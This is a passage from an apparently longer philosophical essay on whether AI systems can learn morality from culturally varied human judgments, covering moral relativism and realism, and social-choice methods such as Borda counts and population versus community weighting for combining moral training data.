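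People seldom ask a machine for advice about cases like these. They write to a forum such as "Am I the Asshole" because two things they care about conflict, as happened to the woman whose mother-in-law wanted to move in. The core would therefore probably settle only a small share of the questions people ask a chatbot. It could rule out a larger share of the serious wrongs a machine might commit when acting on its own, because many of those are plain theft or violence. These are guesses, since none of these studies sorted real requests to machines by whether a shared core would answer them.

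The shared core is also less useful to a machine that serves people who are strangers to each other. A rule against stealing from one's own group would not stop a machine in one country from helping its user defraud someone in another. The machine needs a rule that also protects outsiders, and the ethnographic evidence for such a rule is weaker than the main result suggests.

It is also unclear how stable the core is. The field reports in the 60-society study appeared over about 300 years, half of them before 1968, so they often describe ways of life that have since changed. Eriksson's survey found that everyday norms had become more permissive over twenty years, except for the most vulgar and inconsiderate behaviour. Chatbots may also make people's answers more alike, and researchers could later mistake that similarity for long-standing human agreement. Wu and Piper have already faced a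 version of this problem. They asked participants not to use AI but still discarded about 12 per cent of the morals because they looked too much like a language model's.

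## Whether the objection depends on moral relativism

Societies can share values but rank them differently, and some people take this as a sign that morality is relative. They argue that if it is, a machine cannot learn what is right by studying people, because people can only show it what is right for them. The cultural objection therefore seems to follow from relativism, but a critic who relies on relativism faces a dilemma.

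If relativism is true, no moral standard exists apart from those of particular cultures or persons, so nobody can blame a machine for failing to meet one. If relativism is false and some moral claims are true everywhere, then one culture's opinions are fallible evidence about those truths. Researchers handle biased evidence by collecting more from other places, looking for the cause of the bias and correcting for it. In either case, it seems that better data and methods could meet any objection the critic has.

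Some philosophers, such as emotivists and error theorists, reject both relativism and universal moral truths. Like relativists, they deny that there is a standard the machine could fail to meet, so they can be grouped with relativists here. LaCroix and Luccioni think a moral benchmark would fail even if moral facts exist, but their reason is unrelated to culture.

### Mackie, Harman and Wong

In *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977), the Australian philosopher J. L. Mackie asked why some societies approve of monogamy and others do not. He thought such judgments reflect people's participation in different ways of life, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mackie's Arguments for the Moral Error Theory* explains. He thought people in monogamous societies approve of monogamy because they live that way, and that they did not adopt it after discovering it was right. The rival explanation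 is that objective moral facts exist and some cultures perceive them less well than others. In a passage quoted in Philosophy Level's *Mackie's Argument from Relativity*, Mackie finds this less plausible because most of those perceptions would have to be "seriously inadequate and badly distorted".

Philosophers call this the argument from relativity, but Mackie was not a relativist. He held that there are no objective values. Many philosophers therefore class him as an error theorist, although *Mackie Was Not an Error Theorist* argues that he was no kind of moral nihilist. He also held, in a passage collected in *J. L. Mackie*, that a view about the status of morality need not change anyone's judgments about what to do. Someone who agrees with Mackie can therefore still condemn a machine for helping a thief. More agreement between cultures would not have changed his mind, since he denies,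 in the section reprinted as *Extract 8* (2017), that sharing values makes them objective. The agreement that ethnographers have found on helping kin and respecting property therefore does not prove moral realism.

The American philosopher Gilbert Harman defended relativism, but his *What is Moral Relativism?* (1978) begins by setting aside differences that are only differences of custom. Jack ought to drive on the left in England and Mary ought to drive on the right in France, but both are following one rule, to drive on the side that law and custom prescribe. Delphi's mistake about left hands may involve the same kind of difference. If everyone should avoid disgusting their hosts, then even a non-relativist can say that eating with the left hand is wrong in Colombo and harmless in Denver.

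Harman claims that a moral demand can apply to one person and not to another, even though the second person is subject to other moral demands. He means a difference that cannot be explained by a more basic moral demand that applies to both of them in different circumstances. He derives this claim from two assumptions. The first is that a moral demand applies to a person only if she accepts it, or fails to accept it only because of ignorance, poor reasoning or a mental defect such as confusion. The second is that people without any of these failings can accept different demands. His example comes from Richard Brandt's study *Hopi Ethics* (1954). It seemed to Harman that typical middle-class Americans accepted a stronger demand not to make animals suffer needlessly than a typical Hopi did, and that neither ignorance nor irrationality explained the difference.

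One objection is that something must explain why D applies to A and not to B, and that the explanation will be a moral principle covering them both. Harman replies that the explanation concerns rationality. Because A and B start from different commitments, it is rational for A to accept D but not for B to do so.

His first assumption is more open to attack. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004), many would say that a moral judgment can apply to someone who has no motive to follow it. Harman suspects that some professional criminals who kill for gain have made no mistake of fact or logic, and he accepts the uncomfortable consequence that the demand not to kill does not apply to them. Those criminals live in the United States, so moral differences of Harman's kind need not follow cultural borders. A developer who built one model per country would miss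 many of these differences.

David Wong's relativism is more moderate. In *Natural Moralities* (2006) he argues that there is no single true morality, but that human nature and the purposes of morality rule out many moralities. An adequate morality must help people cooperate and lead worthwhile lives. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he contrasts moralities centred on relationships, which stress family and community, with those centred on rights, which stress individual freedom. He also describes "moral ambivalence", in which people find an opposing view reasonable enough to doubt that their own is uniquely right.

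Peterson (2024) reaches a similar view in *Embedding Ethics Into Artificial Intelligence* but rejects relativism. He would judge moral choices by whether they are reasonable rather than whether they are true. Two reasonable people can disagree about whether an app that tracks infections is worth the loss of privacy, but someone who gave privacy no weight would be unreasonable.

If Wong is right, the dilemma is mistaken about relativism. Many moralities can be acceptable while others fall below a standard, so a machine trained by slaveholders would be defective even though no single morality is correct. A machine trained on an adequate morality would go wrong only by presenting it as the only adequate one. Developers could correct both faults by screening out what falls below the standard and telling users that other acceptable answers exist. But someone would have to draw the line between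 adequate and inadequate moralities, and people from different cultures may draw it differently.

### How realists explain disagreement

Moral realists have three main explanations for disagreement between cultures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two of them. People may share a moral value but apply it in different circumstances, or they may disagree about a matter of fact or religion. Suppose two villages disagree about whether grown children may leave a frail parent in the care of strangers. The reason may be that only one village has a good nursing home, or that people in one village believe a parent's soul suffers if a stranger washes the body. In either case, the villagers could still agree about what children owe their parents.

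Where the villagers disagree about that, realists say at least one side has made a moral error, perhaps because its answer serves its own interests. Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, makes the same point about humans and possible future machines with their own ethics. Even if the two agreed on very little, some moral claims could still be true for everyone, because either side could be badly mistaken.

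Mackie would answer that people often respond to an act directly, without applying a general principle, so there is not always a shared principle behind their judgments. That is probably true of much everyday judgment. It weakens the explanation from differing circumstances more than the explanation from error, since people can be wrong about something they condemn without reflection.

Relativists also appeal to upbringing. In Lu's reconstruction, they argue that we should not fault people for a verdict we would probably share if we had grown up among them. We can't test this by raising the same person twice, but a developer can retrain a model on another culture's judgments, and its verdicts will usually change. However, people who grew up in medieval Europe also learned different things about the plague, and they were wrong about its cause. If a belief depends on upbringing, it needs some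 support besides the fact that someone holds it, but that doesn't make it false or only locally true.

### Using a machine away from home

A critic can accept relativism and still say that Delphi made a mistake about Sri Lanka. Kagan points out in *Answering Moral Skepticism* that a relativist can recognise facts about what a given person may do. If her society's code permits an act, she may do it, and anyone who denies this is "simply mistaken". A machine that applied American standards to her would then be making an ordinary mistake of fact. Harman would call its verdict a misuse of language, because the machine judges her by a morality she does not accept.

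This argument works only if the standards that count are those of the person being judged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this view agent relativism and says it is less common than appraiser relativism, on which the standards that count are those of whoever is judging. For an appraiser relativist, Americans who judge Sri Lankans by American standards make no mistake. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), a set of course notes, draws a similar conclusion from the idea that everybody should follow their own society's code. We would then follow our own code when judging other societies, and relativism would change nothing. It's also unclear whose standards count as a machine's own, since it belongs to no society and its developers, raters and users may live in different countries.

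Where the criticism succeeds, the fault is practical. Harman compares "wrong" to "tall". A man can be tall for a man without being tall for a basketball player, and it makes no sense to ask whether he is simply tall. Similarly, "it's wrong" is incomplete until someone says by which morality, so a relativist should be satisfied with a machine that correctly labels each verdict with the morality behind it. For people who accept more than one morality, the machine may need two labels. Harman's example is Antigone, who in Greek tragedy must either disobey the king or leave her brother unburied. Conflicting judgments about her can both be true because she accepts both moralities behind them. The woman whose mother-in-law wants to move in may be in the same position.

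Labelling also requires knowing what people meant by their judgments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises experiments in which researchers describe two people who disagree about a moral question and ask participants whether both could be right. Participants are more likely to say that only one can be right when the disagreement is about robbery than when it is about abortion, and more likely to say so when the two people share a culture. So when two crowdworkers write "it's wrong", one may mean that it's wrong for anybody and the other that it's wrong where they live. A developer could find out cheaply by asking them.

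### Errors that nobody can detect

Moral realism creates a different difficulty. If every culture has made moral mistakes, a machine will inherit some of them. Its developers come from those cultures too, so they may be unable to tell which inherited beliefs are mistaken.

A simple model separates two kinds of mistake. Suppose an act has a true degree of wrongness t on a scale from 0 to 100, and the average verdict in culture g is

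y_g = t + h + b_g

where h is an error that all of humanity shares and b_g is an error peculiar to that culture. Surveying more people in the same culture reduces neither. Averaging over n cultures does reduce the second kind. If the cultures' errors are independent, average out to zero and have a standard deviation of 10 points, the average over 25 cultures will typically be off by about 10/√25 = 2 points, plus h. Real cultures borrow from and conquer one another, so their errors are not independent and the improvement would be smaller.

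Nobody can observe t, so the result can't be checked directly. But if one culture's average is 90 and another's is 20, at least one of them is 35 points or more from the truth. Developers can then look for signs of which average is that far off. A moral view is suspect if it depends on a false belief about the people it harms, if it benefits those who hold it, or if it has survived only because its victims had no say. Slaveholders' views showed all three signs. Angelina Grimké's biblical case against slavery suggests that a group can criticise its own values without a standpoint outside them, though Peterson argues that it cannot.

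If nobody can measure the error, nobody can know that it has fallen to an acceptable level, and a critic might call this an objection in principle. But it shows only that developers can't certify the machine as free of serious error, not that the error will remain. The same uncertainty applies to every judge and every parent. The part of the error that no amount of foreign data could reveal, h, has nothing to do with cultural specificity, because all cultures share it. The doubt may never go away, but it is about human moral knowledge in general.

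Developers cannot avoid the problem by choosing a different theory of ethics. Lu summarises work by Michał Klincewicz and Lily Frank, who argue that a machine giving moral advice may treat a bias as a moral fact if it is built on the assumption that such facts exist, and may preserve the same bias as an attitude if it is not.

### Imposing contested values

Gabriel thinks a company could wrong people by imposing disputed values on them even if those values were true. This charge does not depend on relativism, and relativism makes it harder to defend. "It is wrong to impose your values on others" is itself a moral claim, so a relativist must say that it too holds only by some standards. If the company's own culture approves of spreading its values, an agent relativist has to say that the company does nothing wrong.

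The American Anthropological Association faced this difficulty in 1947, when it declared during the United Nations debate on human rights that moral values are relative to cultures. According to Pomona College, the Association was clearly thinking of Nazi Germany, but it did not ask who could say that the Nazis were wrong. Instead, it relied on the hopeful claim that different cultures really agree. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers think relativism does not imply tolerance.

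A relativist can still object to imposition by her own standards. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* says that relativists typically deny that judging other societies requires a non-relative foundation. But her objection will persuade the company only if the company shares some norm against domination. A realist can hold that the company wrongs people even if it shares no such norm. On either view the problem is political, because a fair process might solve it but better data would not.

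### Disagreement that outlasts the facts

If two groups knew all the relevant facts, reasoned without error and still disagreed, their disagreement would support Harman's second assumption. It would also be a problem for realists who expect informed people to agree, though a realist could still say that one group had missed a truth that the other recognized.

If a developer discovered that fully informed groups still disagreed on a question, collecting more judgments would never bring them together, so a machine that gives advice should present both answers and say who holds them. A machine that has to give everyone one answer, like the software that allocates a kidney, would have to act on a standard that some fully informed people reject. This is probably the closest the argument from disagreement comes to an objection in principle, but it counts equally against a transplant committee and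 against handwritten rules. Lu repeats a common complaint that relativists offer no criterion for deciding between conflicting moral systems. Without one, the hospital allocating the kidney would need a procedure the families can accept.

Probably no one could recognise such a case, because no group has ever known everything relevant, and an observer can't rule out a difference of belief that nobody thought to ask about. Harman knew the evidence was unsettled. He cites Brandt's remark that psychological theories gave no uniform answer, and claims only that neither philosophy nor psychology had produced a strong case against his view.

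The two sides would also disagree about what counts as full information. Suppose someone knows that an animal is in pain and doesn't care. Harman would say that she may have all the facts and still not accept the demand. A realist may say that she isn't fully informed, because she has failed to appreciate what pain is. The philosopher Philippa Foot gives the realist some support in an essay also called *Moral Relativism*, which argues that using the concept of morality at all makes certain human goods and evils relevant. This is an argument about concepts, so no survey could settle it.

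A more modest test is to show groups that disagree the same evidence and measure how the gap between them changes. Suppose 70 per cent of parents in one country and 30 per cent in another approve of smacking children. If evidence about its effects reduces the gap from 40 points to 15, much of the disagreement was about facts, and a chatbot that explains the evidence will do more good than one that reports local opinion. The remaining 15 points might be a difference in values, or might shrink further with more evidence. The gap could also widen if the parents' earlier agreement had rested on a mistake they shared.

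## How to choose among cultural sources of moral data

If two groups still disagree after seeing the same evidence, a developer who has to finish a machine cannot wait for them to agree. Somebody has to decide whose judgments go into the training data and what to do when those judgments conflict. *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2020) divides this task into three decisions: whose views count (standing), how to find out what those views are (measurement), and how to combine them into one output (aggregation).

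Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute argues that designers who hope to stay out of ethics by letting a machine learn it from society can't do so, because they have to make all three decisions before the learning starts. A designer could tell the machine to work out for itself who should have a say, but the designer would still have to choose whom the machine consults about that. Baum compares this to women's suffrage. In the United States and other countries, women first got the vote because men voted to give it to them.

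An invented case shows how much depends on these decisions. A developer asks three communities whether an adult child is obliged to follow the parents' wishes about marriage. The answer is yes for 70 per cent of people in Community X, which has 60 million people, 30 per cent in Y, which has 30 million, and 10 per cent in Z, which has 10 million.

Those percentages depend on how they are measured. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how heavily people discount future gains and losses. The estimated discount rates ranged from minus 6 per cent to infinity, and he attributes much of the spread to differences in procedure. He also imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. A car that learned from her behaviour would speed, but one that learned from her answers about how she ought to drive would save energy. Similarly, a survey in X might find 70 per cent support for obeying parents even if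 most couples there had chosen each other.

### One set of votes, three winners

The way votes are combined can change the result even when nobody disputes the votes. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 voters and three options. Suppose the options are that the parents, a community elder, or the child decides whom the child marries.

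| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | parents | elder | child |
| 4 | parents | child | elder |
| 9 | elder | child | parents |
| 4 | child | parents | elder |
| 2 | child | elder | parents |

The Borda count gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second. The child gets 25 points, the elder 24 and the parents 20, so the child decides. Instant runoff eliminates the option with the fewest first places, which is the child, with six. Four of those six voters then back the parents, who beat the elder by 12 to 11. A rule called ranked pairs compares two options at a time. The parents beat the elder by 12 to 11, the elder beats the child by 13 to 10, and the child beats the parents by 15 to 8, so each option loses to one other. The rule resolves this by dropping the narrowest win, the parents' over the elder, and the elder decides.

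Developers who train a model on human ratings are already using a voting rule, usually without calling it one. Raters compare two answers at a time, and a reward model learns to give each answer a score that predicts the comparisons. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that with unlimited data and no restriction on the scores, the usual method ranks answers by

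Borda(y) = E[P(y ≻ y′)]

which is the share of raters who prefer answer y to a rival answer y′, averaged over the rivals the model might have produced. This favours an answer that most people find acceptable over one that some love and others hate. Many developers first replace each split vote with the majority's choice, and the method then ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win. In the example above, each option wins one contest, so the result would be a three-way tie.

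Near-duplicate options can also change the winner. Suppose the model words the elder option in two ways and the voters are indifferent between them. If a tie counts as half a vote, each version of the elder option now gets 35.5 points and the child option gets only 35. Language models often produce several versions of the same answer, so an answer can gain an advantage just by having more versions.

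Raters can also exaggerate. In another example from Conitzer and colleagues, someone thinks an answer deserves 3 out of 10 but expects two other raters to give it 6. If this person enters 0 instead, the average drops from 5 to 4. The median is 6 either way, so exaggerating would achieve nothing. A developer who collects ratings from communities that know they disagree has good reason to prefer the median.

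### Counting people or counting communities

Weighting each community by its population treats every person alike, wherever they live. In the marriage example, the share who say yes is

0.6 × 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.30 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.52

and the machine's answer is yes. A developer would apply this criterion by drawing 60 of every 100 judgments from X.

The weakness of the method is that Z's answers cannot change the result on this question, because the total would still be 51 per cent if everybody in Z said no. The result is also fragile, because it would become a no if support in X fell from 70 to 66 per cent. Weighting by population also involves an unstated decision about standing, or who counts. Baum points out that about a quarter of the world's people are under 15. Suppose the percentages come from adults, who make up half of X but four fifths of Y and Z. Weighting by the number of adults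 would then give about 47 per cent, which is a no.

Weighting by population also gives a larger community more influence, however it became large. Baum warns in a later paper, summarised in GCRI's *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, that people who want to influence such a machine could try to change who makes up society, through fertility policy or even genocide. If the rule counted only the living, a people destroyed by genocide would then have no weight.

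Giving each community the same weight protects small ones from losing every time. The United States Senate gives each state two senators because of a compromise in 1787 that protected the smaller states. For the marriage question, the average is (70 + 30 + 10)/3, or about 37 per cent, so the answer is no. The dataset would need as many judgments from Z as from X.

Each person in Z then counts six times as much as a person in X, which the people of X may reasonably resent. The result also depends heavily on who lists the communities, since people dispute where one culture ends and another begins. If X consists of four regional peoples who all answer the same way, there are six communities instead of three, and the average rises to 53 per cent. Baum compares this kind of problem to gerrymandering, in which politicians draw district lines to suit their own party. Mixed families add to the difficulty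 because, as Wu and Bodhwani note, the weighted sum is valid only if the groups do not overlap.

A developer could also ask how strongly people feel, since the yes in X might be weak and the no in Z strong. But Baum observes that many people hold values they refuse to trade for anything. If one person thinks disobeying a parent is absolutely forbidden and another thinks the same about interfering with a marriage, their views have infinite strength in opposite directions. Capping the strength of views would resolve the conflict, but it would misrepresent what both people believe.

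### Where the machine works and whom it affects

If a machine follows the moral judgments of the place where it is used, it answers yes in X and no in Y and Z. Few people then have to live with a standard that most of their neighbours reject, and the developer needs only to label each judgment with its place of origin. Conitzer and colleagues compare this to a group of friends who can't agree on a restaurant and go to different ones.

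They also mention collecting the feedback first and then grouping people by their answers. That would put the 18 million people in X who say no in the same group as the 21 million in Y and the 9 million in Z who agree with them. A system based on that group's feedback would serve them much better than a national one, provided each of them could choose which system to use.

Neither kind of split helps when a daughter lives in Y and her parents live in X. Her assistant would tell her that she is free to make her own choice about marriage, while theirs would tell them that she owes them obedience. Conitzer and colleagues warn that systems with different goals may come into conflict, as these two assistants might if they were negotiating the wedding.

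Perhaps the people whom a decision affects most should have the most say, whatever their culture. Baum traces much of the appeal of learning from society to the intuition that people should have a say in decisions that affect them, and Conitzer and colleagues also start from the people affected. On the marriage question, a developer would collect extra judgments from unmarried adults. If only 45 per cent of those in X said yes, even X's answer would change.

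Deciding who is affected is hard, though. Parents in X may expect to live with the couple for thirty years, and they would say that the marriage affects them too. Baum's example is a self-driving car that learns from its passengers how fast to go, while its pollution affects everyone else. Some of the people the pollution will harm are not born yet, so somebody would have to answer for them. The criterion is still better than the usual practice of giving standing to whoever signs up for paid online work. It also lets the developer check whether the dataset includes the people its verdicts are about.

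### Better judgments instead of more judgments

A developer could use only the judgments on which different traditions agree. If communities with different religions and histories reach the same view, that view is less likely to be a local quirk, and nobody has to live under a foreign standard. X, Y and Z do not share a majority view on the marriage question, so the developer would delete it from the dataset. A chatbot's answer to that question would then depend on the rest of its training, as with the statements left out of the public's constitution for Claude.

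Narrower questions may produce more agreement. Majorities in all three communities might agree that a child should hear the parents out and that nobody should force a marriage. These points would not settle the broader question, but they would help someone who has to talk to her parents. The communities could also agree because they share a prejudice, so agreement does not prove that a view is right.

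Judgments also differ in how much thought went into them. A crowdworker who judges a stranger's marriage in ten seconds may answer differently after hearing from the family. Conitzer and colleagues cite research on kidney allocation that found people can become indecisive when their answers have moral implications. A form that offers only yes and no would not distinguish their guesses from firm judgments. To collect considered judgments, a developer could give people the relevant facts, more time and an "unsure" option, then ask them again a week later. Conitzer and colleagues also suggest asking people to justify their rankings with principles from a fixed menu, so that a model can learn to apply each principle separately.

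It is risky to change what people said to what they would have said if they had thought harder. Conitzer and colleagues worry that someone could use such corrections to remove inconvenient feedback. Baum doubts that more thought always helps, citing the philosopher David Benatar, who reasoned carefully and concluded that it is wrong to have children. It therefore seems safer to have real people reconsider their answers, and to keep both the quick and the considered answers in the data.

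Recognised experts and admired people are an obvious source of considered judgments. Voting rules normally treat all voters alike, but Conitzer and colleagues say that AI developers might give more weight to experienced evaluators. Baum reports that some early work on machine ethics aimed to copy "morally praiseworthy human behavior". Génova and colleagues' objection applies here, because the developer must already know who is worth copying. Letting each community name its own experts avoids this problem but builds in the community's hierarchy. If X names its elders, most of them will be parents with children to marry off. Experts are more useful as advisers on what the developer should consider, such as the law and the outcomes of arranged marriages, than as voters with extra weight.

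### Dissenters, correction and consent

Training machines on majority opinion is risky if moral progress usually starts with a minority. Kenward and Sinclair (2021), in *Machine morality, moral progress, and the looming environmental disaster*, argue that machines that learn majority values may make those values harder to change. People trust machines that give the answers they expect, so companies that want customers will build in the values most customers already have. Users then consult the machine on moral questions, as some non-religious Jews ask a rabbi to decide their medical dilemmas, which leaves campaigners fewer chances to persuade them. Kenward and Sinclair compare this to English employment law, where rules written for masters and servants outlived that relationship, partly because later law relied on them.

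Kenward and Sinclair reject the remedy of teaching the machine the campaigners' values, because an engineer who picks one minority's values has no mandate from anyone else, and because people tend to resent moral advice from do-gooders and outsiders. They also expected machines to be bad at persuading people, since they thought machines could do little more than offer sensible reasons. That expectation now looks doubtful, because they wrote before chatbots could argue with a user for hours. If chatbots do persuade well, a chatbot that repeats majority opinion is a bigger obstacle to change than Kenward and Sinclair feared.

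They admit that they had little direct data, so the size of the effect is unknown. But their argument is a good reason to include a culture's own dissenters in a dataset, along with the dissenters' reasons. In X, three people in ten reject the duty to obey. A proportional sample would include them, but a model that always gives the most common answer would never express their view. A developer can store minority reasons separately and train the model to mention them.

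Recruitment criteria can also exclude dissenters. Yao and colleagues, for example, admitted participants only if their nationality, residence, language, family background and self-described identity together showed lasting ties to the culture. This sensibly excludes people who know little about the culture, but it might also exclude a woman who left X to escape an arranged marriage.

Some dissenters are ahead of their time, but others want to revive customs that most people were glad to lose. Kenward and Sinclair offer a partial test. A change in values counts as progress if it leads people to act in ways that make large-scale catastrophic suffering much less likely, without a matching increase in human rights violations. This may help a developer assess a climate campaigner's views, but it does not help with views about marriage. Developers who include dissenters should therefore let users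 hear their views without having the machine endorse them.

A source is also better if people can correct it. Where a culture's members argue in public, bad views have at least met some opposition. Once the data are in a model, the developer can record when each judgment was made, repeat the survey every few years and let users report mistakes. But a system open to everyone's corrections may serve only the people who use it most. People who sent more messages to Microsoft's chatbot Tay in effect had more influence on it, and Baum thinks that one vote per person might have produced better results. Developers therefore need to limit how often one person can make corrections.

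People who post a quarrel on a forum are asking strangers about that quarrel, and they haven't consented to become a machine's moral standard. Asking the source community first shows respect and may bring in better data, because members can explain what an outsider would misread. But community leaders could refuse precisely because the data include their critics. A community that refuses also loses influence over a machine that its people may use anyway. If X withholds its data, the population-weighted share of yes answers falls from 52 to 25 per cent. Consent is therefore a condition on how a developer may use people's data, and it gives no reason to think that their judgments are right.

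### Whether choosing a criterion begs the question

Each criterion for choosing among cultural sources expresses a value. A developer who weights cultures by population treats individuals as equals, while one who gives each community the same weight treats communities as equals. Developers therefore need some value to choose a criterion, even though the criteria were meant to help them choose values.

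In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Kevin Baum and Marija Slavkovik (2025) argue that, in general, combining people's preferences only moves the hard moral choices designers face, often to a place where they are harder to see. They present this as a disagreement with Conitzer and colleagues. The gap is probably smaller than that suggests, since Conitzer and colleagues leave open whether democratic norms such as equal votes should apply to AI.

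A developer who already knows the percentages can get the answer they want by choosing the weighting rule. The answer on marriage is yes if communities are weighted by population, but no if they are weighted equally. Choosing the rule before collecting the data or publishing the answer under several rules would prevent this, but neither would show which rule is right.

One reply is that nobody has to settle on a criterion first. Rawls's reflective equilibrium lets people revise criteria and judgments in light of each other. A developer might begin with population size as her criterion and then imagine that 52 per cent of the people in X, Y and Z want to ban Z's language. If she is more confident that the ban would be wrong than that majorities should decide, she will limit what majorities can decide. She then has to ask whether they can decide about other people's marriages.

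This is how people revise most of their moral views, and its circularity isn't damaging, because they can give up any criterion or judgment that conflicts with the others. Benatar's example counts against it less than it seems to, since someone who finds his conclusion incredible may keep that judgment and reject one of his premises. The more serious weakness is that people who start with different moral views may end with different ones. A developer from Z will probably conclude that majorities have no right to decide whom anyone marries, while an equally careful developer from X may conclude that marriage is a decision for the family.

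Another reply is to look for an overlapping consensus on the criteria themselves, which many moralities might accept for their own reasons. Plausible candidates include hearing those affected, correcting factual errors and not pretending to speak for people, though nobody seems to have tested how widely people accept these as rules for choosing data. But people who agree on a criterion may still disagree about how to apply it. Parents and children in X, for example, could all accept that the people affected should decide, and still disagree about whether the parents are among them.

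The most modest reply is to rule out bad sources without ranking the rest. A developer can reject a dataset in which husbands answered for their wives, one collected where a wrong answer could lead to arrest, or one whose verdicts rest on false beliefs about the people they condemn. Kenward and Sinclair's test of progress similarly identifies some changes as improvements without defining a perfect morality. Ruling sources out still requires values, just as their test relies on human rights, but these values are fewer and less disputed than those needed to choose the best source. Several sources will usually remain, and this method can't choose among them. If the surveys in X, Y and Z were all honest, for example, it wouldn't settle the marriage question.

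None of this gives a developer a neutral standpoint, but the choice of sources need not be arbitrary, because some criteria hold up against confident moral judgments and others do not. Handwritten rules face the same regress. As Seth Baum points out, even a utilitarian machine must either count future generations or leave them out.

### What each kind of machine needs

A machine that only describes opinion doesn't need a rule for combining X, Y and Z. It can report 70, 30 and 10 per cent, and the best sample of each community is one that matches its population, dissenters included. Giving extra weight to experts or considered judgments would be a mistake here unless the results were labelled that way, because the machine would be reporting what people might think instead of what they do think. If a user asks for the overall figure, 52 per cent is correct as long as the machine adds that this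 counts people, not communities.

Place of use is a sensible first criterion for choosing data for a machine that gives advice, but it is not enough. A woman of 26 in X who asks whether she must marry the man her parents chose needs to know that most people around her would say yes, since she will have to live among them. She also needs to know that three in ten would say no, and why. Considered judgments, including those of people who have faced the same choice, will help her more than a larger number of quick ones. The relative sizes of the three communities hardly matter, because 30 million strangers in Y have no particular claim on her decision. The developer should still rule out the worst sources, so that the machine never tells her to accept a forced marriage, whatever the local figures.

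A machine that makes decisions must meet the most demanding conditions. Suppose a housing agency in X uses software to decide whether to tell parents that their adult daughter has applied for a flat of her own. Most people in X may think the parents should know, but the daughter bears most of the risk, and nobody can undo the disclosure. The criteria that best fit this case are a say for those most affected, the exclusion of bad sources and a real chance of correction before the software acts. Majority opinion is a reasonable way to settle what remains, such as how long the agency should keep her file. A father in X may answer that the decision affects the whole family and that the agency has taken his daughter's side. He would be right, but the agency would have taken his side if it had told him about the flat. It should still give him its reasons and a way to appeal.
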